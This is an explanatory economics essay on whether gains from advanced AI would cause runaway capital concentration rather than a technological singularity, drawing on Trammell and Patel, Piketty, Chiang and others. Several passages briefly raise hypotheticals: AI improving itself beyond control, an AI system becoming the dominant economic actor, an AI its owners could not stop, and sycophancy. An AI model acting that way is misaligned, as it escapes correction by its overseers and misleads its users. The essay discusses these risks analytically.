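# Would concentrated gains from advanced AI lead to runaway capital accumulation rather than a technological singularity?

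## Capital, concentration and the meanings of singularity

Artificial intelligence can raise output as earlier machines did, by letting people make more with the same effort. Writers on AI have also described two processes in which the gains would compound. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that improves the next AI systems, so each gain speeds the next. In runaway capital accumulation, the owners of AI systems, data centres and robots earn most of the income these produce, reinvest it in more of them, and own a larger part of the economy each year. Some writers expect accumulation to be the one that happens, or think it the greater danger. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the author and lawyer Matthew Butterick argues that AI would gradually corrode liberal democracy even if it worked as intended and no malicious person controlled it, because it only has to amplify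 a concentration of capital that is already under way.

Claims like this are hard to assess while their main words have several meanings, and "singularity" is the worst offender.

### Three uses of "singularity"

The oldest of the three concerns machines. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The word "singularity" goes back to the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress heading for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in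 mind, but the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, made superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, Vinge thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030.

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which technology, driven by machines that design better machines, advances too fast to predict or control. Yudkowsky (2007), an early theorist of AI risk, complained that people conflate three claims under this name. The first is that technical change accelerates along smooth curves, the second is that nobody can foresee what minds smarter than ours will do, and the third, from I. J. Good, is that intelligence feeds back into the making of intelligence. The strong forms of these claims conflict. For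 example, anyone who uses a smooth curve to date the inventions of 2099 is assuming that the future past smarter-than-human AI can be foreseen. Good's claim is the one that matters for a comparison with capital, because capital accumulation is also a feedback loop.

In economics, "singularity" has a separate meaning: a point after which economic growth rises sharply. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether rapid improvement in computing and AI could bring one about. He set the threshold at growth above 20% a year, a pace at which an economy doubles in under four years. By the paper's figures, US productivity grew about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. Faster computers alone would not produce a singularity, because people need physical goods such as food, and making most things takes labour, energy and materials as well as information.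 The paper's central question is therefore how readily information and the machines that process it can replace everything else in production. On US data running to about 2015, Nordhaus judged that an economic singularity was not near.

In the newest use of "singularity", the term refers to concentrated power. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, coined "capital singularity" for an extreme in which very few actors, perhaps only one, hold the financial, informational and market power. They reason that once AI lets everybody extract value from public information, those with the capital to act on it will be the ones who profit. Their definition doesn't depend on the growth rate or the level of machine intelligence, so an economy that had stopped growing could reach a capital singularity, and the dominant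 actor might be a person, a firm or an AI.

The mathematical sense of the word is stricter than any of these. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "singularity" for a curve that goes to infinity at a definite date. He is not sure that anyone working on the subject expects a real quantity to do this. Some factor left out of the model would take over first.

### Capital, labour and full automation

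Capital means everything productive besides human work. In a barber's shop it is the chair and the scissors, and in the AI industry it is chips, buildings, power plants and software. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay revised in January 2026, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use hammers to illustrate how each additional unit of capital is less useful to a worker. A worker with two hands gets a lot of use out of one hammer, some out of a second, and very little out of a third. The extra output from one more unit of capital is its marginal product, which roughly sets the interest rate, the income an owner can earn in a year from each unit.

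The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to owners. The capital share in rich countries has historically ranged from 20% to 40%, according to Trammell and Patel, though it has lately reached 44% in US business outside farming. The statistic is rough. Nordhaus computed it as everything other than employee compensation, which includes wear and tear on equipment, mineral royalties and the earnings of people who run their own businesses. A self-employed plumber's takings can therefore be counted partly as capital income.

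Whether the capital share of income rises or falls as owners accumulate depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. It is the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using capital. It also determines how far the return on capital falls relative to wages as capital accumulates. Suppose capital per worker grows by 10%. If the elasticity is one half, the return on each unit of capital falls by about 17% relative to wages, so owners as a group have more capital but a smaller share of income. Economists call capital and labour gross complements in this case. If the elasticity is 2, the return falls by only about 5%, and the owners' share grows because the extra capital more than makes up for the lower return. Capital and labour are then gross substitutes. If the elasticity is exactly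 1, the two effects cancel and the shares don't change.

Under full automation, machines can do all economically valuable work, so the supply of human labour no longer limits output. Capital then substitutes for labour across the economy, in the way that a machine that cuts hair by itself replaces a barber, whereas scissors need a barber to use them. Trammell and Patel's definition requires that every good or service either can technically be automated or has a close substitute that can, and that capital is abundant. Some jobs could remain. People might still pay to watch human athletes and musicians, as long as they regard the machine-made alternatives as close enough that their spending does not drift steadily towards the human version.

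Labour's share of income can fall without workers' living standards falling. In a simulation with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and rapidly improving information capital, Nordhaus found that the capital share headed towards 100% while wages grew ever faster, because total output grew faster than labour's share shrank. This result may not be a good guide to a fully automated economy.

### Market power, ownership, the capital share and inequality

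People arguing about AI and wealth tend to conflate four quantities. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Ownership concentration is the degree to which a few people hold most of the wealth, regardless of which firms they invest in. The third is the capital share, defined above. Income inequality is how unevenly income, including both wages and returns on wealth, is distributed among people.

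One calculation connects the last three. If all wealth earns the same return, a group's share of national income equals the labour share times its share of all wages, plus the capital share times its share of all wealth. With a capital share of 30%, a group with 10% of the wages and half the wealth receives 7% of national income from work and 15% from ownership, or 22% in all. If the capital share rises to 100%, the same group receives 50% without buying any more assets.

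The high capital share in many AI forecasts alarms people because wealth has been more unequal than income in every recorded time and place. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for US wealth, and well above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the publicly traded stock that households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. If everyone held their wealth in the same index fund, a capital share of 100% would raise the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.75. The actual figure would probably be higher, because poorer households have much of their wealth in their homes, which aren't used to build computers or robots.

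The arithmetic does not include market concentration. Two private firms grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots, but this barely affects the national distribution of income because carrots account for so little of that income. Even the capital share is an imperfect stand-in for inequality. The economist Brian Albrecht uses it that way in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* to keep a reply to Trammell and Patel simple, but calls this a big assumption.

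Two invented cases show how far the four can come apart.

Suppose a single company sells all the AI services in a country and every citizen holds one equal, unsellable share in it. Market concentration is total, but ownership of the company is not concentrated at all. The company charges more than competing firms would and returns the extra profit to citizens as an equal dividend, so heavy users of AI lose on balance and light users gain. The higher price also prevents some sales, and the dividend doesn't make up for that loss. Now suppose the company expands until its profit makes up most of national income. The capital share is very high, yet incomes are more equal than before because an equal dividend has replaced unequal wages. A high capital share therefore produces inequality only when people own unequal amounts of capital.

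Even with equal shares, a handful of managers could decide what this company builds and whom it serves. Vincent and colleagues count that as consolidation too, because they use the term for both larger pools of capital and more concentrated power to direct them, including the delegation of decisions to one executive or agent. By their definition, a monopoly that everybody owned equally could move a country a good way towards a capital singularity while income inequality stayed close to zero.

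In the opposite case, one family owns a thousand robot-run farms that sell identical grain. No farm is big enough to move the price, and the law keeps the farms competing with each other. A competition authority that looked only at each farm's market share would see no problem. Customers pay only the cost of production, but that cost includes the going return on capital, all of which goes to the family. If grain is 1% of national income and 40% of that goes to capital, the family receives 0.4% of national income, which is a huge fortune but has little effect on the overall distribution. If the family owns every industry in this way and machines do all the work, it receives all national income, even though every market is perfectly competitive.

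Breaking up large AI firms would therefore do nothing about the grain family, and a programme that gave every citizen shares would leave the monopolist's managers in charge. Evidence that a few firms dominate AI shows market concentration, but conclusions about who ends up rich also depend on ownership and the capital share.

### Why a self-reinforcing loop need not explode

A loop is self-reinforcing when its result strengthens its own cause, as when owners reinvest their profits or an AI system helps to build its successor. Such loops can run at very different speeds. Suppose an investor reinvests all returns. If the rate of return falls as the stock of capital grows, each round adds proportionally less, and the fortune may level off. At a constant 5% a year, the fortune doubles about every fourteen years for as long as the rate lasts. If the rate rises with the size of the fortune, each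 doubling comes sooner than the last, and only this kind of growth should be called "explosive". Some evidence supports this last possibility. The economist Thomas Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, a finding Trammell and Patel cite as part of the case that the fortunes of the rich can outgrow everyone else's.

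AI research has the same range of outcomes. Ord includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out in "recursive self-improvement", and shows that a single feedback equation can produce slowing growth, linear growth, exponential growth or a blow-up, depending on how strongly current ability raises the pace of further gains. The early part of a curve is a poor guide to which of these is happening, because growth that starts out exponential often turns out to be the bottom of an S-curve that flattens when it meets some limit.

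Concentration is measured in shares, and a share cannot exceed 100%, so a concentration loop must eventually level off, however fast it begins. Wealth can also become highly concentrated without growth accelerating. If two families start with equal wealth, and one fortune grows at a constant 7% a year and the other at a constant 5%, perhaps only because the families save different amounts, the faster-growing fortune will make up 72% of their combined wealth after 50 years and 98% after 200 years.

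Explosive growth can also happen without further concentration. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that after a technological singularity AI would do all the work, including founding businesses, and everyone would have roughly equally good AI investment advice. Everyone's wealth would then grow at the same rate, so each family would keep its place in the wealth ranking. Trammell and Patel doubt that the rates would be equal, since some people save more than others and some investments are open only to the rich. On their account, inequality keeps widening.

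### What "rather than" would have to mean

These examples give little reason to treat the two processes as mutually exclusive. Either one could run away alone, both could, or neither. In some ways, one could even reinforce the other. Ord notes that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. An essay on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do roughly whatever people can), *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, adds that however sharp the singularity, abundance will still be finite and something must allocate it, so ownership would still matter.

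*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) argues against the view that people could live as shareholders off an economy run by AI systems. Beren doubts that human owners would keep their position by default once that economy became competitive, even if they began by owning all the capital. If so, rapid technical progress might undo the concentration of wealth in a few human hands, though the new holders could also be few.

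"Rather than" can express at least two claims, which need different support. One is a ranking of dangers, in which both processes may happen but concentrated wealth and power would do more harm or be more likely to cause harm. Supporting it requires a comparison of probabilities and damage. The other is a forecast that owners will reinvest the gains from advanced AI until a small group holds most wealth and power, while AI systems' improvement of their successors levels off or stays slow enough to predict and control. Even strong proof of concentration would establish only that owners were pulling ahead. The forecast also needs either independent evidence that self-improvement stalls or a mechanism by which concentration stalls it.

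## The claim that concentrated ownership is the main danger

The best-known version of the argument is the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's 2017 essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. It starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries, keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and ends up destroying civilisation to cover the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang argued that every technology start-up would like to behave this way, growing exponentially and wiping out competitors until none are left. He thought that when technologists try to imagine superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond the human level, they are picturing capitalism without restraints.

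That is a guess about psychology, and it could be right whether or not such machines are possible. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that there will never be fusion power. But Chiang also had a more ordinary worry, which this objection doesn't address. Google, Facebook and Amazon dominated their markets without raising prices for consumers, so they escaped the attention of competition authorities, and it had become almost impossible to run a business online without Google's services.

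*Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, by Olsen, reports that Chiang's 2021 New Yorker essay examined the idea that programs could design better and better versions of themselves without end. He concluded that the idea gets less plausible the more one looks at its assumptions. Around the same time, he told Ezra Klein that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. In the part of the transcript reprinted in the blog post *Ted Chiang*, he extends this to technology in general, saying that people are afraid of how capitalism will use it against them. He later told TIME's Perrigo that a self-improving computer is a really interesting story idea, but that it is jarring to hear people discuss it as something that will happen.

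Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped to found modern AI, also blames capitalism but expects far more of AI. Fortune (2025) reports that when asked whether the big companies' spending on AI could pay off without destroying jobs, Hinton said it couldn't, because the way to make money from AI is to replace human labour. In September 2025 he had told the Financial Times that rich people would use AI to replace workers, making a few people much richer and most people poorer. Fortune quotes him adding that this is "not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". Hinton also expects AI to surpass human intelligence within his lifetime, and he wants developers to build something like a maternal instinct into it, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). His remarks about capitalism therefore don't support the view that concentration will happen instead of runaway AI.

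### Harm from AI that works as intended

Butterick gives the most developed account of how AI could do this damage while working as intended. It draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner's writing about the mechanical tomato harvester. The harvester worked well and was very productive, but it was so expensive that only well-funded growers could buy one, and the others couldn't compete with them. By Winner's account, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs were lost.

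Butterick expects AI to have the same effect on a much larger scale, since its makers are mostly selling a way to replace workers. Businesses that buy AI could lose out as well. A firm that replaces its knowledge workers with a vendor's AI gets the same output for less, but its competitors can buy the same AI, so the output becomes a commodity and no longer sets the firm apart. Once the firm has shown that there is money in the market, the vendor can sell directly to the firm's customers. If this is right, AI would take income from many owners of capital as well as from workers, and the gains would go to a much smaller group than owners of capital as a whole.

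Butterick grants, for the sake of argument, that living standards would rise anyway. The benefits still have to get from the AI companies to everyone else, and Butterick thinks the companies would rather hand them out directly, as the old company towns did, than pay high taxes. People who rely on a company for food and health care will hesitate to vote against its interests. The company could also cut off its critics, whereas the First Amendment prevents the US government from taking away people's unemployment benefits for criticizing it.

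Butterick draws a comparison with oil states, where a government that lives on revenue from one resource doesn't need to tax its citizens and so has less reason to answer to them. Venezuela was a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s and is now an authoritarian state. The parallel is loose, as Butterick admits, because oil is tied to a place and limited in supply, and AI is neither. Norway also fits the comparison poorly, because it put its surplus oil money into a public fund and remained a robust democracy, though Butterick points to social costs there too. This suggests that a country's institutions can matter more than where its income comes from.

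### Why cheap information might favour large owners

Only the tomato growers with money survived. Vincent and colleagues try to explain why AI would similarly favour the biggest owners throughout the economy, starting with the price of information.

Information costs almost nothing to copy. Competition pushes the price of any good towards the cost of producing one more unit, so the price of information tends towards zero and whoever paid to create it struggles to earn the money back. Societies have worked around this problem with patents, copyright, public research money, secrecy and monopolies. Experts can also make a living from a published result that anyone may read, if few other people can see what it is good for.

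AI removes much of the difficulty of understanding new inventions. Suppose a university publishes a recipe for a cheaper battery. Without AI, a few dozen specialists might have seen its value, but with AI, ten thousand small firms understand it within a week. Understanding it is no longer an advantage, and the remaining barrier is capital, so the profit goes to firms that can pay for a factory.

Large pools of capital have not always earned better returns than small ones. When small hedge funds do better than large ones, for instance, has been an open question. Vincent and colleagues argue that AI will give larger pools the advantage. Investors would then do best by pooling their capital as far as possible and handing control to a few decision-makers, human or AI, who pursue only returns. They see no natural limit to this pooling short of the capital singularity, since every merger would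 make the combined pool worth more than its parts.

Vincent and colleagues also argue that an actor that stops to test its systems, or lets outsiders inspect them, grows more slowly than a rival that does neither. They therefore expect the race to favor actors who set safety and accountability aside, whether the winner is a person, a company or an AI system.

This argument has no measurements of how returns vary with size behind it, and the battery case shows where it could break down. If five rich companies understand the recipe and each builds a factory, they will compete the price down until none of them earns more than the ordinary return on a factory. The big owners pull ahead only if something keeps the number of factories small, such as a secret improvement or a cost so high that the market has room for just one. Thousands of small savers can also fund a factory together by buying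 shares, which concentrates the capital while its ownership stays spread out. The point about safety also assumes that carelessness is profitable, but a bad accident could cost a reckless company more than it gained by hurrying.

### Whether fear of superintelligence is a distraction

If wealth and power are already concentrating, talk of superintelligence may be drawing attention away from it. In 2017, Chiang considered whether technology companies were spreading the fear deliberately and decided they weren't, because Mark Zuckerberg would then have been giving the loudest warnings, and he was complacent about AI. O’Sullivan is less charitable in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, arguing that executives who warn of catastrophe while building the systems they warn about can present themselves as humanity's guardians. They can use that role to justify enormous investment, little regulation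 and leaving decisions to very few people.

Even if O'Sullivan is right about who benefits from fear of superintelligence, the fear could still be justified. Flood insurers profit when people worry about floods, but a flood may still come. Judging whether superintelligence is coming requires separate evidence.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tries to supply that evidence. The paper makes the distraction argument and adds a case against an intelligence explosion:

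- **No example so far.** No AI system has kept improving itself in an open-ended way. By El Louadi's account, every experiment that tried for this got modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off.
- **People still do the designing.** Human researchers came up with every major advance in AI architecture between 2023 and 2025. Even when AI systems search for better designs, people choose where they search and what counts as better.
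- **Progress is smooth.** Performance has improved predictably as computing power and data grew, across more than six orders of magnitude, with no sudden bend upwards.
- **Progress is getting more expensive.** If AI were speeding up its own development, each improvement should take less money and effort. El Louadi instead has annual research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025. Over the same period the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

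Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Yearly gains on MMLU had to shrink as models approached the maximum score of 100%. El Louadi calculated the smooth curve from the growth in computing power, using a formula that links computing power to performance, so the curve would stay smooth even if AI had begun to improve its own algorithms. I. J. Good predicted an explosion once a machine could design machines better than people can. Until such a machine exists, sixty years without an explosion is little evidence against his prediction.

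The record also ends in November 2025, so it doesn't cover models released in 2026. El Louadi concedes that the record doesn't rule out later acceleration, and asks only that people give near-term catastrophe a low probability and first deal with harms they can already observe, including the concentration of computing power.

### The argument in four premises

Nobody in this group sets out the whole argument in order. Assembled from their work, it goes roughly like this:

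1. AI raises the return on capital, and raises it most for the largest owners and firms.
2. Those owners reinvest most of what they earn.
3. Nothing spreads the gains out again quickly enough, whether taxes, competition, law or a change in who owns what.
4. AI systems will not improve themselves without limit, or it will matter less if they do.

The conclusion is that concentrated ownership is the main danger from advanced AI.

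Trammell and Patel consider machines that can do every job, but the premise about returns (1) doesn't require them. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues that the present boom reduces demand for labour, because spending on AI is crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing, and a data centre employs very few people for what it costs. He expects slower wage growth, and conceivably falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

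El Louadi's own paper contains one of the better reasons to doubt the premise. It describes the AI boom as a bubble and borrows the economist David McWilliams's name for the chips, "digital lettuce", because they lose their value so quickly. If the chips lose their value before they earn back their cost, AI will have made many rich people poorer. El Louadi can still say that a few firms control most of the computing power, but a burst bubble would make runaway accumulation less likely.

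Reinvestment (2) is easy to observe in companies. In late 2025 Fortune reported that Bloomberg expected Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon to raise their yearly capital spending from $360 billion to $420 billion. But the argument also needs the people who own the companies to reinvest, and people spend money, give it away and divide it among their children.

The argument depends most on premise (3), that nothing corrects the spread, and this premise is mostly about politics. Butterick argues that workers won reforms after the Gilded Age because industry needed their labour and government needed their votes, and that AI would end industry's need for their labour. O'Sullivan gives a smaller example from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had supplied most of the company's money, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed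 him, and staff threatened to leave in large numbers. Altman returned and the board members resigned. One company's dispute can't prove much about whole countries, but in this case a board had the formal power to restrain an executive and couldn't use it.

A hypothetical example shows how the premises about returns, reinvestment and correction work together. Suppose a small group owns half of a country's wealth, and everyone else's wealth grows at 3% a year. The group earns a 5% annual return, spends two percentage points of it and reinvests the other three, so its share stays at half. If AI raises the group's return to 8% and it still spends two points, it reinvests six and owns about 67% of the wealth after 25 years. If the government also taxes away half of that 8% return, the group has only two points left to reinvest, and its share falls to about 44% over the same period. The group has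 the higher return and reinvests in both AI cases, so the tax determines whether its share rises or falls.

This example doesn't assume that AI keeps improving. The return rises once and stays at the new level, so the group would still pull ahead even if all AI research stopped the next day. The tomato harvester is a real case of this, since about 85% of the growers disappeared even though the machines could not improve themselves. The first three premises can therefore be true whether or not AI improves itself (4). Self-improvement matters only for the step to the conclusion that concentration is the *main* danger.

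Rapid AI self-improvement could even strengthen the premise about returns if better AI replaced more workers and the same few companies owned it. People can therefore worry about concentration without dismissing the possibility of a technological singularity.

### Likely, more important, or instead

The conclusion comes in three strengths, and people often defend a weak one and then write as if they had established a strong one.

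The weakest version of the claim is that concentration is likely. It requires only the premises about returns, reinvestment and the lack of correction. Hinton and Krugman both say something similar, and Vincent and colleagues expect concentration unless the people who produce information learn to bargain collectively over its use.

To say that concentration is more important than runaway self-improvement is a larger claim. Butterick argues that fewer things have to go wrong for concentration to happen, because AI only has to strengthen existing trends, and compares human extinction to a lightning strike and the slow loss of democracy to a cancer. That is a reasonable point about probability, but how much a danger matters also depends on how bad it would be. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, cite a survey in which 38% of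 computer scientists put the chance of a catastrophic outcome such as human extinction at 10% or more. Someone who agreed with those scientists could think extreme concentration five times as likely as extinction and still worry more about extinction, because it would be more than five times as bad. None of the writers who rank concentration first weighs probability and severity together in this way.

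Whether concentrated ownership is a worse danger than loss of control may not matter if both have the same cause. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the real danger may be capitalism rather than AI. They accept that AI may be able to improve itself recursively, and they argue that competition, profit and speed pull developers away from safety. The selection effect that Vincent and colleagues describe supports this argument. If a rush for market share makes both dangers more likely, slowing it would help with both.

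The strongest claim, that concentration will happen **instead** of runaway self-improvement, requires the stronger form of the premise about self-improvement (4). Chiang comes close to this claim, since he thinks the intelligence explosion is implausible and the power of large companies is a real problem. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, flatly states that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI, but that would not show superintelligence is impossible. El Louadi writes fiercely but claims only that the probability is low in the near term.

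Concentrated ownership might itself stall AI progress, through a process that Vincent and colleagues describe for a different purpose. If a few AI companies capture most of the value of information, other people have less reason to research, write and publish. The supply of fresh training data shrinks, and AI improves more slowly or even gets worse in some respects. This would hold back AI only while progress depended on new material from people, and the extra computing power that richer companies can buy could outweigh the effect.

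### Separating technical problems from capitalism's problems

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders discuss Chiang's remark that fears about AI are mostly fears about capitalism. They agree that who controls the technology matters a great deal, but they distinguish two kinds of problem. An AI that mixes up facts or falls for a stupid trick has a technical problem. Whether AI benefits most people, who pays for its electricity and whether publishers are paid for their work are questions about incentives in a capitalist system.

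Their example is an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The doctor could use that time to listen to patients and explain things properly, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which one happens.

If Schneier and Sanders are right, the premise about returns to capital (1) depends less on AI itself than it seems to, because the same assistant can save a doctor's time or replace four doctors. The premise that nothing corrects the spread (3) becomes a prediction about political will. They want governments to tax and redistribute profits, enforce competition law strongly and make companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI. They also point to Apertus, a model that public institutions in Switzerland built on public computers with data licensed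 for the purpose. One public model is not a rival to the largest companies, but it shows that a model can be built without the profit motive.

Their distinction also counts against the strongest version of the thesis, because who owns AI and whether anyone can control it are separate questions. A company owned equally by every citizen could still build an AI system that its owners couldn't stop.

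Schneier and Sanders don't separate technical problems from economic ones as cleanly as they would like. They count sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a technical problem, but they explain it by developers' choice to train models that please people, which looks a lot like a response to market incentives. They also argue against slowing AI down, and praise Chinese developers for giving away smaller and cheaper models. Giving models away weakens the control of a few owners, but it also makes any dangerous abilities the models have available to anyone who wants them, so a remedy for concentration can make a technical risk worse.

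## Capital accumulation when machines replace workers

The wealthy group in the earlier tax example earned 8% a year no matter how much it invested. Real returns may fall as owners build more machines, and whether a fortune can keep compounding depends on how far they fall.

Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that returns on capital stay high enough for wealth to keep concentrating. The rich save a larger share of their income and earn more on their savings. He argued that their share of wealth therefore grows from one generation to the next, until a government redistributes it or a shock such as a war or a spendthrift heir breaks it up. People often shorten the argument to r > g, where r is the return on wealth and g is the growth rate of the economy. If a family earns 5% a year on its wealth and spends a fifth of that return, its wealth grows at 4%. If the economy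 grows at 2%, the family's wealth doubles relative to national income about every 35 years.

Most economists think Piketty was wrong about the past. Trammell and Patel agree in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, but expect him to be right about a future in which machines can do all the work.

### Why more capital can mean less income for owners

The standard objection to Piketty is that capital accumulation corrects itself, which Trammell and Patel explain with an analogy to wells in a desert. A small group owns every oasis and sells the water. If one owner digs another well, that owner earns more and the price of water falls slightly for the rest. If they all keep digging, the fall in price eventually outweighs the extra sales, so their combined income ends up lower than when they started and the benefit goes to the people who drink the water. Ordinary capital works this way because it needs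 workers. Each extra machine makes the other machines a little less useful and the workers a little more valuable.

If robots need no operators, owners could multiply them many times over without running out of workers to run them, so each robot's earnings would fall slowly or not at all.

Economists put numbers on the difference with the constant-elasticity production function, which Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use to survey what AI could do to growth and wages. Leaving out the terms for technology, it is

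Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital matters. The exponent ρ equals (ε − 1)/ε, where ε is the elasticity of substitution. If competition pays owners and workers the marginal product of what they supply, the capital share is

capital share = a·k^ρ / (a·k^ρ + 1 − a)

where k is capital per worker, measured so that today's level is 1. There is a simpler way to say this: for every dollar of wages, owners receive a/(1 − a) × k^ρ dollars.

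If a is 1/3, owners start with 50 cents for every dollar of wages, a capital share of 33%. If the elasticity is 2, ρ is 1/2, so a tenfold rise in capital per worker multiplies the 50 cents by the square root of ten, to $1.58, or about 61% of income. A hundredfold rise brings it to $5, or about 83%. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1, and a tenfold rise cuts the 50 cents to 5 cents, or about 5% of income.

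The same formula gives wages and returns, here as multiples of today's level:

| | Elasticity 0.5, capital per worker ×10 | Elasticity 2, capital per worker ×10 | Elasticity 2, capital per worker ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | 5% | 61% | 83% |
| Wage | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Return on each unit of capital | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Owners' total income | 0.2 | 5.4 | 40 |

The left-hand column shows the swamp, where owners have ten times as many machines but a fifth of the income. In the other two columns, owners gain far more than workers, but wages also rise because workers are still useful and have more equipment. Even with an elasticity of 2, the return on each unit of capital keeps falling, but it can't fall below a third of today's level. Albrecht's reply to Trammell and Patel is mainly about whether that floor is high enough for owners to keep investing.

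### Was Piketty wrong about the past?

Most estimates of the elasticity are below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Inventors have also put most of their effort into saving labour, which only makes sense if labour is the scarce input. If robots and workers did the same job, someone with a thousand robots and a hundred workers would gain ten times as much from improving the robots by 1% as from improving the workers by 1%. If capital could already replace workers, each advance in technology could also permanently raise the growth rate, because machines would multiply faster without needing more people. Instead, the richest economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries.

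Piketty's evidence comes from Britain and France, which both had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than they had before or have now. With an elasticity below 1, scarcer capital should have taken a bigger share of income, but capital's share fell slightly. Piketty's defenders think the critics haven't dealt with this properly. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* complains that very few critics even try to explain why the rate of profit stayed near 5% a year while the amount of capital swung widely. Trammell and Patel offer two explanations. Both governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. The wars had also destroyed a great deal of capital, and rebuilding machines that workers already know how to use need not lower the return much.

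The economist Matthew Rognlie objected that Piketty did not account properly for depreciation. Suppose a machine brings in 15% of its price each year and loses 10% of its value, so the owner keeps 5%. If accumulation cuts the 15% to 12%, the gross return falls by a fifth, but the owner's net return falls from 5% to 2%. Owners would then need two and a half times as much capital to earn the same net income. According to Trammell and Patel, once Rognlie corrected for depreciation and changing prices and left out housing, capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions in twentieth-century Britain and France, as the standard view predicts. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, reports that Rognlie also found that much of the measured rise in the capital share is housing and markups rather than productive capital. However, Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty,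 depreciation and the elasticity of substitution* reported on a working paper suggesting that Rognlie's critique was less powerful than economists had thought.

The critics are probably right that a constraint has held inequality back for centuries, but full automation would remove it. If Piketty is right instead, the constraint was never strong, so the disagreement matters less for the future than one might expect.

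### Machines that build machines

At the elasticity of 2 used in the worked example, machines are imperfect substitutes for workers. In the extreme case they are perfect substitutes, and the production function becomes Y = AK + BL. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if A is constant, the stock of machines grows exponentially without any more workers, and labour's share, BL/(AK + BL), approaches zero. If A rises, growth accelerates. For example, the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

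As in Nordhaus's simulation, pay doesn't have to fall when workers' share of income vanishes. If robots can substitute perfectly for people, wages stagnate or keep growing at their old slow rate, but if people remain even slightly different from robots, wages rise rapidly. Wages can also fall in an economy that Trammell and Korinek describe, where owners can put their capital into either robots or equipment for human workers. As robots improve, owners move capital away from the equipment. If equipment receives a third of the income in the human sector, wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves at least half as fast as the robots do.

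Trammell and Patel cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median date for machines able to do all human work was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. The survey predates the models of 2025 and 2026, so its dates may be too late. Trammell and Korinek give an argument for expecting this economy that doesn't depend on a date. If a machine that does everything a worker does can be built at a fixed price, however high, wages will eventually exceed that price, provided they keep growing until then.

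Land and minerals might stop runaway accumulation, because robots can't make more of them. Trammell and Korinek put the natural-resource share of income below 5%, with little sign of a rise. If it stays at 5% after full automation, capital's share rises from 33% to 95%, and the growth rate rises by more than a factor of ten. By their formula, an economy whose technology improves by 1% a year would go from about 1.5% growth to 20%. If resources are harder to replace, their owners' share of income would instead rise towards 100%, and growth would stall.

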